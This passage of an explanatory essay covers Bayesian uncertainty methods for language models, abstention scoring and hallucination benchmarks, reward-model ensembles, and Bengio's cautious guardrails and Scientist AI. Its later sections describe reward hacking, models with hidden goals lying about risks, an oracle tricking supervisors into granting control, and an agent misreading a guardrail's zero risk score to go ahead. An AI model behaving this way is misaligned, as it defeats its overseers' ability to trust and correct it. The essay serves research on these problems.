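3. Search for the largest σ that changes the loss on 500 training examples by no more than about 0.3 per cent.

If the weights can vary a lot without affecting the fit, the data haven't determined them precisely. Under certain assumptions, the search gives the same result as a form of variational inference. Shi and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points. The first three columns are for tasks they had fine-tuned the model on. For the last column, they fine-tuned it on OpenBookQA and tested it on college chemistry.

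| Method | ARC-Challenge (science) | Winogrande, medium (sentence puzzles) | OpenBookQA (science) | College chemistry (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 16.4 | 13.8 | 9.8 | 32.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 13.7 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 30.9 |
| Deep ensemble of adapters | 13.5 | 11.2 | 8.2 | 18.9 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 9.3 | 3.5 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| BLoB | 5.4 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Ordinary adapter with added noise | 11.6 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 14.6 |

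BLoB was far better calibrated than the ensemble on familiar tasks. This was a clear success for variational inference, which had often done badly on images. On chemistry, its lead was only about two points. The main comparison left out temperature scaling, the simple alternative that had come closest in the earlier study.

BLoB made fine-tuning 8 to 21 per cent slower. The search for σ took about 20 minutes at the smallest batch size and less at larger ones. Most of the extra computation comes when the model makes predictions, because both methods average ten runs of the whole language model. Laplace-LoRA added only 1 to 5 per cent to the memory needed for fine-tuning.

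### When a single number does as well

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. On one standard question set, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and the training-free method at every model size. Larger models were better calibrated even with an ordinary adapter. On another task, the Bayesian methods led when there were few training examples, but the lead disappeared as the data grew.

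They also found that the usual tests leave a pretrained model little to learn. Fine-tuning a Qwen3 model on ARC-Challenge raised its accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent, because the model could already answer most of the questions. On such a task, they write, Bayesian adaptation is mostly a "very expensive and complex" way to calibrate a model on familiar data. They added tasks that leave more to learn, including one in which the model chooses the equation that produced a given graph. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on that task from 67.3 to 96.6 per cent.

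The Bayesian adapters did better in this setting. Each model started with ten labelled graphs and repeatedly selected ten more to be labelled, using total uncertainty for ordinary adapters and disagreement between samples for Bayesian ones. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA then gave higher probabilities to the correct answers. This is more encouraging than the image results, where choosing by epistemic uncertainty had no advantage. However, both the model and the selection rule changed, so we can't tell which one helped. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that the winning method did well partly because it restricts the adapter too tightly for the adapter to overfit a few examples.

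In a test of covariate shift, the model answered questions about medical scans with added noise. Accuracy fell for every method. Ordinary adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers, while most Bayesian ones became much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive, and it needs only one run per question. Laplace-LoRA needs few resources for fine-tuning, but it used far more memory than the other methods when answering questions, and the gap widened with model size.

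Samplawski and colleagues advise anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier to collect some held-out data and use temperature scaling. They recommend Bayesian adapters when the base model contains little information about the subject and labelled data are scarce. In those conditions, samples from the better methods often outperformed deep ensembles, and the methods took less time to train.

New versions keep appearing. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that their adapter reduced calibration error by up to 84 per cent on models with 7 to 30 billion weights, and that fine-tuning took about 1.2 times as much computation. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) switches parts of the adapter on and off at random, much as dropout does, and still averages ten runs.

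### What a frozen base model leaves out

A posterior over an adapter covers only the changes that fine-tuning could make to the weights. Shi and colleagues prove this for their method. If the adapter's matrix B has eight columns, the noise can move each column of a 4,096-row weight matrix in only eight of 4,096 directions, and the variance in the other 4,088 is zero. Many of the model's matrices usually have no adapter, so the posterior doesn't cover them.

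All the sampled models therefore share the same pretrained weights. Suppose a model wrongly learned in pretraining that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a hospital then fine-tunes it on radiology questions. Different samples of the adapter may disagree about a scan, but they will probably all still name Sydney. Sampling the adapter does vary the answers on other subjects, but the amount of variation depends on how loosely the radiology examples constrain the adapter, not on how well the base model learned geography.

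This is reasonable if the hospital only needs to know whether it has enough radiology examples. It doesn't address errors about facts learned in pretraining, which are the errors that worry most chatbot users. A posterior over all the weights could cover those errors in principle, but nobody can compute an accurate one for a model of this size. Larger networks also tend to disagree less with each other, so even a full ensemble might reveal little.

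### Measuring uncertainty in free text

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. But this number depends on the answer's wording as well as its truth. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only 0.12, even if every alternative wording would have expressed the same fact.

Another approach is to ask the model to assess its own answer. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2022, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and measured the probability the model gave to the token "True". Larger models did this better, and seeing several of their own answers first helped. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would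 get a question right. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of questions, but the predictions were less well calibrated on those questions.

Semantic entropy compares the meanings of several answers instead. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford, including Gal, published the best-known version in *Nature* in 2024. The system answers the same question about ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A second language model checks each pair of answers and groups the two together if each implies the other. The entropy across the groups is the uncertainty score.

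Suppose ten answers about Australia's capital all have different wording. Five mean Canberra, three Sydney and two Melbourne. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is

0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 1.49 bits

| Ten differently worded answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 2 Melbourne | 3.32 bits | 1.49 bits |
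| 10 Canberra | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |
| 10 Sydney | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |

Grouping answers by meaning separates the first row from the second, which counting exact wordings can't do. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues reported that this method had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for the ordinary entropy of the text and 0.698 for a version of Kadavath's self-assessment. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all far weaker than those of 2026.

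The last row of the table shows why no method based on sampling can detect a consistent error. If the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.98, all ten samples will be Sydney about 82 per cent of the time. A thousand samples would only estimate the 0.98 more precisely. An ensemble fails in the same way when all its networks mistake a white trailer for sky. Farquhar and colleagues recognised this limit and aimed only to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. Detecting a consistent error requires information from outside the samples, such as a search result.

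Shi and colleagues object that semantic entropy doesn't capture a model's true uncertainty, because it uses no distribution over weights. The standard entropy formula counts variation in one fixed network's answers as aleatoric. But a model that spreads its guesses about a scientist's birthday over many dates does so because it lacks knowledge, since the date itself isn't random. Similarly, Young's eight small networks all learned to give nearly even odds and stopped disagreeing. A single model's probabilities can therefore reflect ignorance that disagreement between models doesn't measure.

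To avoid repeated sampling, researchers have also tried probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In 2024, Jannik Kossen and colleagues at Oxford trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single run. Other probes learn directly from answers marked right or wrong. Hadas Orgad and colleagues found in the same year that a model's internal activity sometimes encoded the correct answer even though the model consistently gave a wrong one, so probes might detect some errors that sampling can't. But their probes transferred poorly between kinds of questions, so distribution shift remains a problem.

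Most comparisons of these methods have tested the Bayesian ones separately from the rest. Samplawski and colleagues point out that a large 2025 benchmark of uncertainty in language models, by Roman Vashurin and colleagues, included no Bayesian methods, but their own tests leave out semantic entropy and self-assessment. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares uncertainty scores on trivia, school mathematics and programming by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. It remains unclear how much a Bayesian adapter would add to semantic entropy on the same free-text questions.

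### Rewarding a model for not answering

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues traced confident errors to two causes. The first is that some facts appear only once in the training text and follow no pattern that would let a model infer them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data are of this kind, they argue, a pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. The second is that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one per cent chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

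They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. If a model is 60 per cent sure, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so it should decline. This is Chow's rule from 1957. Developers can use the same scoring as a reward in training.

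OpenAI illustrated the trade-off in 2025 by comparing two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22 per cent correctly and declined to answer 52 per cent, and it got 26 per cent wrong, about a third as many as o4-mini.

More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, consists of difficult factual questions about subjects including law, health and software. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as its wrong answers as a share of all the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In autumn 2026, the rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59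 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon answered about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and 5 per cent wrongly, while Opus answered about 65 per cent correctly and 17 per cent wrongly. Carbon ranked higher despite fewer correct answers because it declined, or only partly answered, most of the questions it didn't get right.

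When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave only slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. A leading score of 54 a year later is a large improvement, especially since the new version left out questions that had become too easy. But the improvement reflects both better knowledge and a greater tendency to decline questions.

A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model can separate the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion weights, had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, in an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Testing for this ability would also require knowing how many of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly.

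Developers' own hallucination rates can look very different from those of Artificial Analysis, and the two aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis's calculation leaves out every question the model answers correctly. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2 per cent, which the company changed to 2 per cent the same day. It also lowered the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimates.

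No leading developer appears to have publicly credited Bayesian methods for its models' tendency to decline to answer. The explanation from Kalai and colleagues concerns scoring, which doesn't require a posterior. Developers may use methods they don't describe, but the wide gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini models shows that much depends on training choices with no obvious connection to a distribution over weights.

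### Is Bayesian deep learning needed at scale?

*Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024) makes the main case for persisting with Bayesian deep learning. Its 25 authors include Wilson and Aitchison. It opens with a chemistry question that pairs a code for sulphuric acid with the wrong name, "osmium tetroxide". Microsoft's Bing Chat accepted the name and stated 100 per cent confidence, and Llama 2 accepted it with 90 per cent. Papamarkou and colleagues argue that Bayesian methods can reduce such overconfidence, particularly outside the training data and where data are scarce.

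The example shows a real problem, but it does not show that a posterior would solve it. Two separately developed models gave the same wrong answer, so samples from a posterior might also have agreed on that answer.

Their other arguments have more support. A Bayesian model can use expert knowledge through its prior, and can defer a decision until more data arrive. It can also represent how data vary with time and place, so unlike conformal prediction, it doesn't need old and new cases to be interchangeable. This helps only if the model describes that variation correctly, and the earlier tests under covariate shift show how much damage a wrong prior can do.

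Papamarkou and colleagues call it an open question whether any computationally practical method can beat deep ensembles. They say measuring uncertainty should take no more computation than ordinary training and use, since otherwise it may be wiser to use the computation to improve predictions. They also ask for more convincing applications to large models.

Some of the strongest criticism came from within the field. In November 2024, Ghahramani, who had helped to give dropout its Bayesian interpretation, organised a seminar with three others at Dagstuhl in Germany. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, the seminar's report by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, says that Bayesian methods often "underdeliver in terms of real-world impact". It adds that non-Bayesian methods seemed to be solving problems that Bayesians had hoped to solve, and that unrealistic expectations had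 led researchers to overlook simpler tools such as conformal prediction.

Aitchison questioned whether pretraining needs Bayesian methods at all. If a model reads each passage only once, its loss is always measured on text it hasn't seen, so memorising a passage can't reduce that loss. Aitchison argued that ordinary training then has the same objective as Bayesian averaging. The argument fails when developers repeat their data, which becomes more likely as new text runs out. It also doesn't apply to fine-tuning, which uses small datasets many times, and Aitchison still favoured Bayesian adapters there.

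Eric Nalisnick's group found that treating part of a network as uncertain worked as well as treating all of it that way, and he asked whether a fully Bayesian network could ever have a benefit. That finding supports the use of adapters, but it doesn't supply the missing uncertainty about facts learned in pretraining. Yingzhen Li defended the larger ambition, describing Bayesian networks that need less memory and fewer calculations than ordinary ones, though the work of turning those savings into shorter running times was unfinished.

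The participants debated the motion that "Bayes is useless if we cannot scale to LLMs". Supporters said the field would become irrelevant without large language models. Opponents pointed to scientific experiments and other problems with little data. The participants also said that Bayesian methods allow a model to be updated with new data without complete retraining, a benefit that is hard to get otherwise. They admitted that other methods can sometimes supply uncertainty estimates, which is a notable retreat because those estimates were the main benefit promised in 2017.

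*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down in conversation, so language models need more than better estimates of the two. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. Given only that question, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because more training can't reveal which country the user means. But the chatbot can ask, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. If the user doesn't know either, it becomes irreducible again.

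Semantic entropy would be high for this question even if the model knew every release date. The model should then ask which country the user means or list the dates, rather than decline to answer. Kirchhof and colleagues cite research that found ambiguities of this kind in 56 per cent of the test questions in a collection of Google searches. In another study they cite, the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, identified ambiguous questions with 57 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Models have improved greatly since then, but better training can't give them information that only the user has.

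They want chatbots to detect missing information, ask useful follow-up questions and explain in words which answers remain possible and why. They concede that a number is better when another program must act on it, for instance by comparing it with a threshold, and that epistemic uncertainty is still useful for choosing training data. Their argument shows that even an accurate estimate of epistemic uncertainty wouldn't be enough for a chatbot to decide whether to search, ask or decline, but it doesn't refute Bayesian methods.

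*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that most research still dealt with single questions and answers, although companies were already using language models as agents for long tasks. In a long task, uncertainty can come from the user or a tool as well as from the model, and it changes with every step. The paper used a customer-service benchmark to examine these problems, and listed the lack of detailed tests for agents among the main obstacles.

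## Can Bayesian caution make AI agents safer?

An AI agent on a long task often has no person available to take over uncertain decisions. It could still hold back from an action when plausible models disagree about its consequences. Alignment researchers have tried to use this caution in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and in guardrails, which check an agent's actions before they happen.

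### How training exploits a reward model

People can't score every answer that a language model writes during training. Developers instead ask them to choose the better of two answers, many thousands of times, and train another network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is then

p(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

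Scores of 6 and 4, for example, imply a probability of 0.88. The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores.

Suppose the reward model slightly overrates long answers. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so the answers get longer until they no longer resemble the ones people compared to train the reward model. The score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. This is a harder problem than fog on a road, because fog reaches a car's camera by chance, whereas training searches for answers that the reward model overrates.

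The usual safeguard penalises the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. The penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome.

### Scoring answers by committee

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models instead of one. They tried combining the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or a mean with a penalty for disagreement:

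combined score = mean − λ × variance

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty, and 0.5 worked best in their tests. The table applies the three rules to invented scores from three reward models.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 10, 9, 2 | 7 | 2 | 0.7 |
| C | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean ranks B above A, while the minimum and the penalised mean rank A above B. If the score of 2 reflects a real flaw in B, these two cautious rules stop the language model from exploiting the two reward models that missed it, but if the score is a mistake, the cautious rules reject the better answer.

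None of the rules helps with C. Suppose C is a padded list that people would score 3, but all three reward models overrate lists and give it the same inflated score. There is then no variance to penalise, and the language model learns to write lists.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion weights in place of people, to avoid collecting huge numbers of human judgements. The model picked one answer from each pair, and they trained much smaller reward models on its choices. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of those choices to imitate disagreement between human judges.

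In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and the small reward models picked the best. Measured by the large model's scores, the ensembles' final picks were about 30 per cent better than a single reward model's, and about 75 per cent better when some labels were wrong. There was no overoptimisation with the minimum or the penalised mean, but there was with the plain mean when some labels were wrong.

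Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The cautious rules reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. When some labels were wrong, a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers noticeably worse. The ensembles also helped when the researchers used larger reward models, so they provided a benefit beyond that of a better network.

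### Errors that every scorer shares

An earlier study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), had much less encouraging results. It fine-tuned several copies of one pretrained language model to predict which of two summaries people preferred. Each copy had a different random last layer and weighted the training examples differently. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement between the copies predicted their mistakes poorly.

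To measure this, they trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on some of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities. The rank correlation between disagreement among members and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so even the best ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13 per cent of the variation in error. Using disagreement to choose which 4,096 comparisons to label was no better than choosing them at random.

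Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the model already learned, but this also keeps the members' predictions similar. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller models instead.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this suggestion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models from different random starts and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they ranked different ones first more than half the time.

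The researchers then compared ensembles of five models. In a test on summaries, they used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat an unselected one from the language model.

| Reward model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3 |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3 |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0 |

Separate pretraining more than doubled the ensemble's advantage but required five pretraining runs. Averaging the scores was usually the best way to combine them, or close to it, and taking the minimum was worse. This suggests that most of the benefit came from averaging out individual errors, not from caution about disagreement. Coste and colleagues had found that caution helped more, but their labels came from a neural network, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for summaries and for a chatbot's replies.

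Even ensembles with separate pretraining failed in the way that answer C illustrates. About 8 per cent of the chatbot replies in the human data were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred replies than rejected ones. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half the replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the original. When the reward model scored only factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong. The models in the ensemble all scored these changes as improvements.

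Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to training that moves the answers far from the human data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect Monte Carlo dropout to have the same weakness, because it doesn't measure distance from the data either.

### Cheaper ensembles and better training data

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models into one, which needs no more computation to run than an ordinary reward model. A language model trained with it beat one trained with an ordinary reward model in 79.4 per cent of comparisons judged by a larger language model. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed reward hacking but didn't improve the best result.

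A simplified calculation by Ramé and colleagues shows that averaging reward models' weights reduces the influence of features that only some of the models learn. If each model has a probability p of learning to use some feature of an answer, that feature's influence is proportional to p when the models' predictions are averaged, and to p² when their weights are averaged. If one reward model in five learns a quirk from a wrong label, the quirk's influence falls from 0.2 to 0.04. But if all of them learn to overrate lists, p and p² are both 1, and the error remains in full. The method also works only if the reward models share their pretraining, which makes their errors alike. And since it leaves just one set of weights, disagreement between models can't be used as a warning.

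Other researchers kept the penalty for disagreement and looked for a way to measure it with less compute. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) seeks an uncertainty estimate that works with any trained reward model and doesn't need an ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later designs, including ensembles of small adapters and networks that send each answer to specialised parts of one model. This routing generally makes a reward model slower to run.

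A more direct remedy for shared errors is to change the training data. Liu's 2025 paper *RRM* adds examples designed to stop a reward model from relying on irrelevant features of an answer. This raised accuracy on a standard test of reward models from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. Language models trained with the improved reward model also won 52.5 per cent of comparisons in a test that corrects for length, up from 33.5 per cent. The method uses no posterior, but it can reduce an error that every member of an ensemble would share if the added examples cover that error.

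### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply similar caution to actions. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which. The members could vote on whether an action is dangerous, but the one with the right theory may be outvoted. If the committee instead adopts its most pessimistic member's estimate, the true probability of harm can't be higher than that estimate.

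Some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail uses a posterior over theories of the world, not over a network's weights, to decide which estimates count. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The invented example below has four theories about one action.

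| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm under this theory | Kept at α = 0.08? | Kept at α = 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.90 | no | yes |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posterior, is 8.6 per cent, so a rule based on the average allows the action if the limit is 10 per cent. The cautious guardrail blocks it, because its estimate is 30 per cent at the higher α and 90 per cent at the lower one. Disagreement between models therefore affects the decision in a way that it didn't in medical referral, where Chow's rule used only the average.

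The guarantee depends on how α compares with the prior probability of the true theory:

α < δ × P(true theory)

If this holds, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the harm of any action, however much data has arrived. The true theory generated the data, so its posterior probability is unlikely ever to fall far. The chance that it ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ. The guardrail keeps the true theory as long as its posterior stays above α, because the total that posterior is compared with can't exceed 1. The highest harm estimate among the kept theories is then at least as high as the true theory's.

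The proof is valid and doesn't require new data to resemble old data, but the true theory must be among the candidates. If it is missing, the posterior may concentrate on the closest available theory, which can still be wrong about harm. Each theory must also give a probability for a precisely defined harm, and the posterior must be computed accurately, which is already infeasible for the weights of a large network.

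The guarantee can also make the guardrail too cautious to be useful. To limit the chance of failure to 5 per cent, α must be below 0.005 if the true theory has a prior of 0.1, and below 0.00000005 if its prior is one in a million. With α that small, the guardrail has to keep theories that the evidence makes extremely improbable, and any one of them can block an action by predicting disaster.

### A test with exploding slot machines

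Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the idea in a game with ten slot machines. A hidden pattern of ten zeros and ones determined the average payouts, which left only 1,024 possible theories, few enough for a computer to calculate the posterior exactly. If a payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended, so an agent that sought high payouts also raised its risk of an explosion. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail and setting.

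With α close to zero, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little, while with α close to 1 it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that used the posterior average, and was sometimes worse on both payouts and deaths. With 1,024 equally likely patterns, limiting the chance of failure to 5 per cent requires an α below about 0.00005, which is close to the values at which the guardrail rejected almost every action. The experiment supports blocking actions based on their estimated risk, but it gives little reason to prefer the most cautious theory to the average.

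The limit on the risk of each action also has to be stricter for tasks with more actions. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, has a 93 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to limit excessive caution and how to find a cautious theory quickly. Another is how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in a guardrail that uses a neural network to estimate risk, just as agents can exploit errors in a reward model through reward hacking.

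### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, based a research organisation, LawZero, on this approach. He launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* By September 2026, the governments of Canada and Germany had provided it with CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

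LawZero's central proposal, which Bengio and others published in 2025, is Scientist AI. It would predict what follows from an action without having goals of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in three stages:

1. Software converts the training data into records that separate facts from claims. A measurement counts as a fact. A web page that calls the Earth flat becomes a record that someone made this claim at a certain time.
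2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the posterior probability that a statement is true, given all the records. For every recorded claim, training makes it consider whether the truth of the claim helps to explain why someone made it.
3. Separate code asks the Predictor how likely an action is to cause a specified harm, and blocks the action if the risk exceeds that of not acting by more than a set margin.

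The margin is measured in log-odds. If the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent without the action and 1 per cent with it, the odds rise about tenfold and the log-odds rise by about 2.3. This guardrail relies on the Predictor's own probability, which approximates the posterior average, whereas the 2024 guardrail searched for the most cautious plausible theory. This guardrail's caution therefore has to come from the margin and from a refusal to answer when the approximation is poor.

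The 2026 paper mainly addresses the danger that the Predictor itself might develop hidden goals and lie about risks. Its main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

All the Predictors that random initialisation could produce can be grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If, for illustration, R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers.

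The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also measures danger by the posterior rather than by what would actually happen, and it does not establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard. Those were the main concerns in 2017. A Predictor that had learned nothing about trailers crossing a road could satisfy the theorem and still assign a low risk to the car's route.

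The paper presents a design and a mathematical argument, not a working guardrail. It sets requirements for the software that separates facts from claims but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. The Predictor is not meant to be built from an existing language model, though the researchers suggest fine-tuning one on this kind of data to test whether the approach improves safety and reasoning. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes the intended product as an AI that watches, judges and blocks the models that companies already run.

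### Objections to an honest predictor

An AI that only answers questions, called an oracle, can still influence people. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) warns that a skilled oracle might trick its supervisors into giving it more control. Among other remedies, it proposes letting the oracle choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that the danger comes from an oracle with a goal, and that their training method does not encourage the Predictor to develop one. They also bar developers from choosing between versions of the Predictor by how well they performed after deployment, because that would favour versions whose answers changed the world in ways that improved their own performance.

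A network might still acquire a goal by accident and hide it behind plausible explanations. The Predictor must assign a probability to each step of a stated argument, and training penalises arguments whose probabilities are inconsistent. The researchers concede that this can't expose beliefs the network never states. To guard against those, they rely on the theorem, since a hidden goal could cause serious harm only through a long series of coordinated errors.

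The oldest objection is that nobody can compute the posterior. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that a poor approximation doesn't create a hidden goal, and that the system can use wide margins or decline to answer when the approximation error is large. The first point is reasonable, but the second requires the system to know when its approximation is bad, and Bayesian neural networks often failed to do this on unfamiliar inputs.

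The same paper assumes that at least one candidate theory is correct, and justifies this by allowing theories written in language, mathematics or computer code of any length. A collection that broad probably does include a correct theory, but the more theories it contains, the lower their average prior probability and the weaker the 2024 guarantee.

An accurate forecast still has to lead to the right decision. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the benefits and harms, and other code would compare them with fixed limits before allowing the installation. The paper recommends additional, partly independent checks, which could catch some of the Predictor's errors.

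*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes what can go wrong when an agent interprets the forecast itself. An agent handling an appeal to restore a video used SafePred, a different system from LawZero's, to check its next step. SafePred returned a risk score of zero but also an instruction to produce a safer action. The agent treated the zero as confirmation that it had met all the procedure's conditions and went ahead with its original plan. LawZero's design would leave the decision to separate code, so the agent couldn't reinterpret the forecast this way, but a mistaken score of zero would still let the action through.
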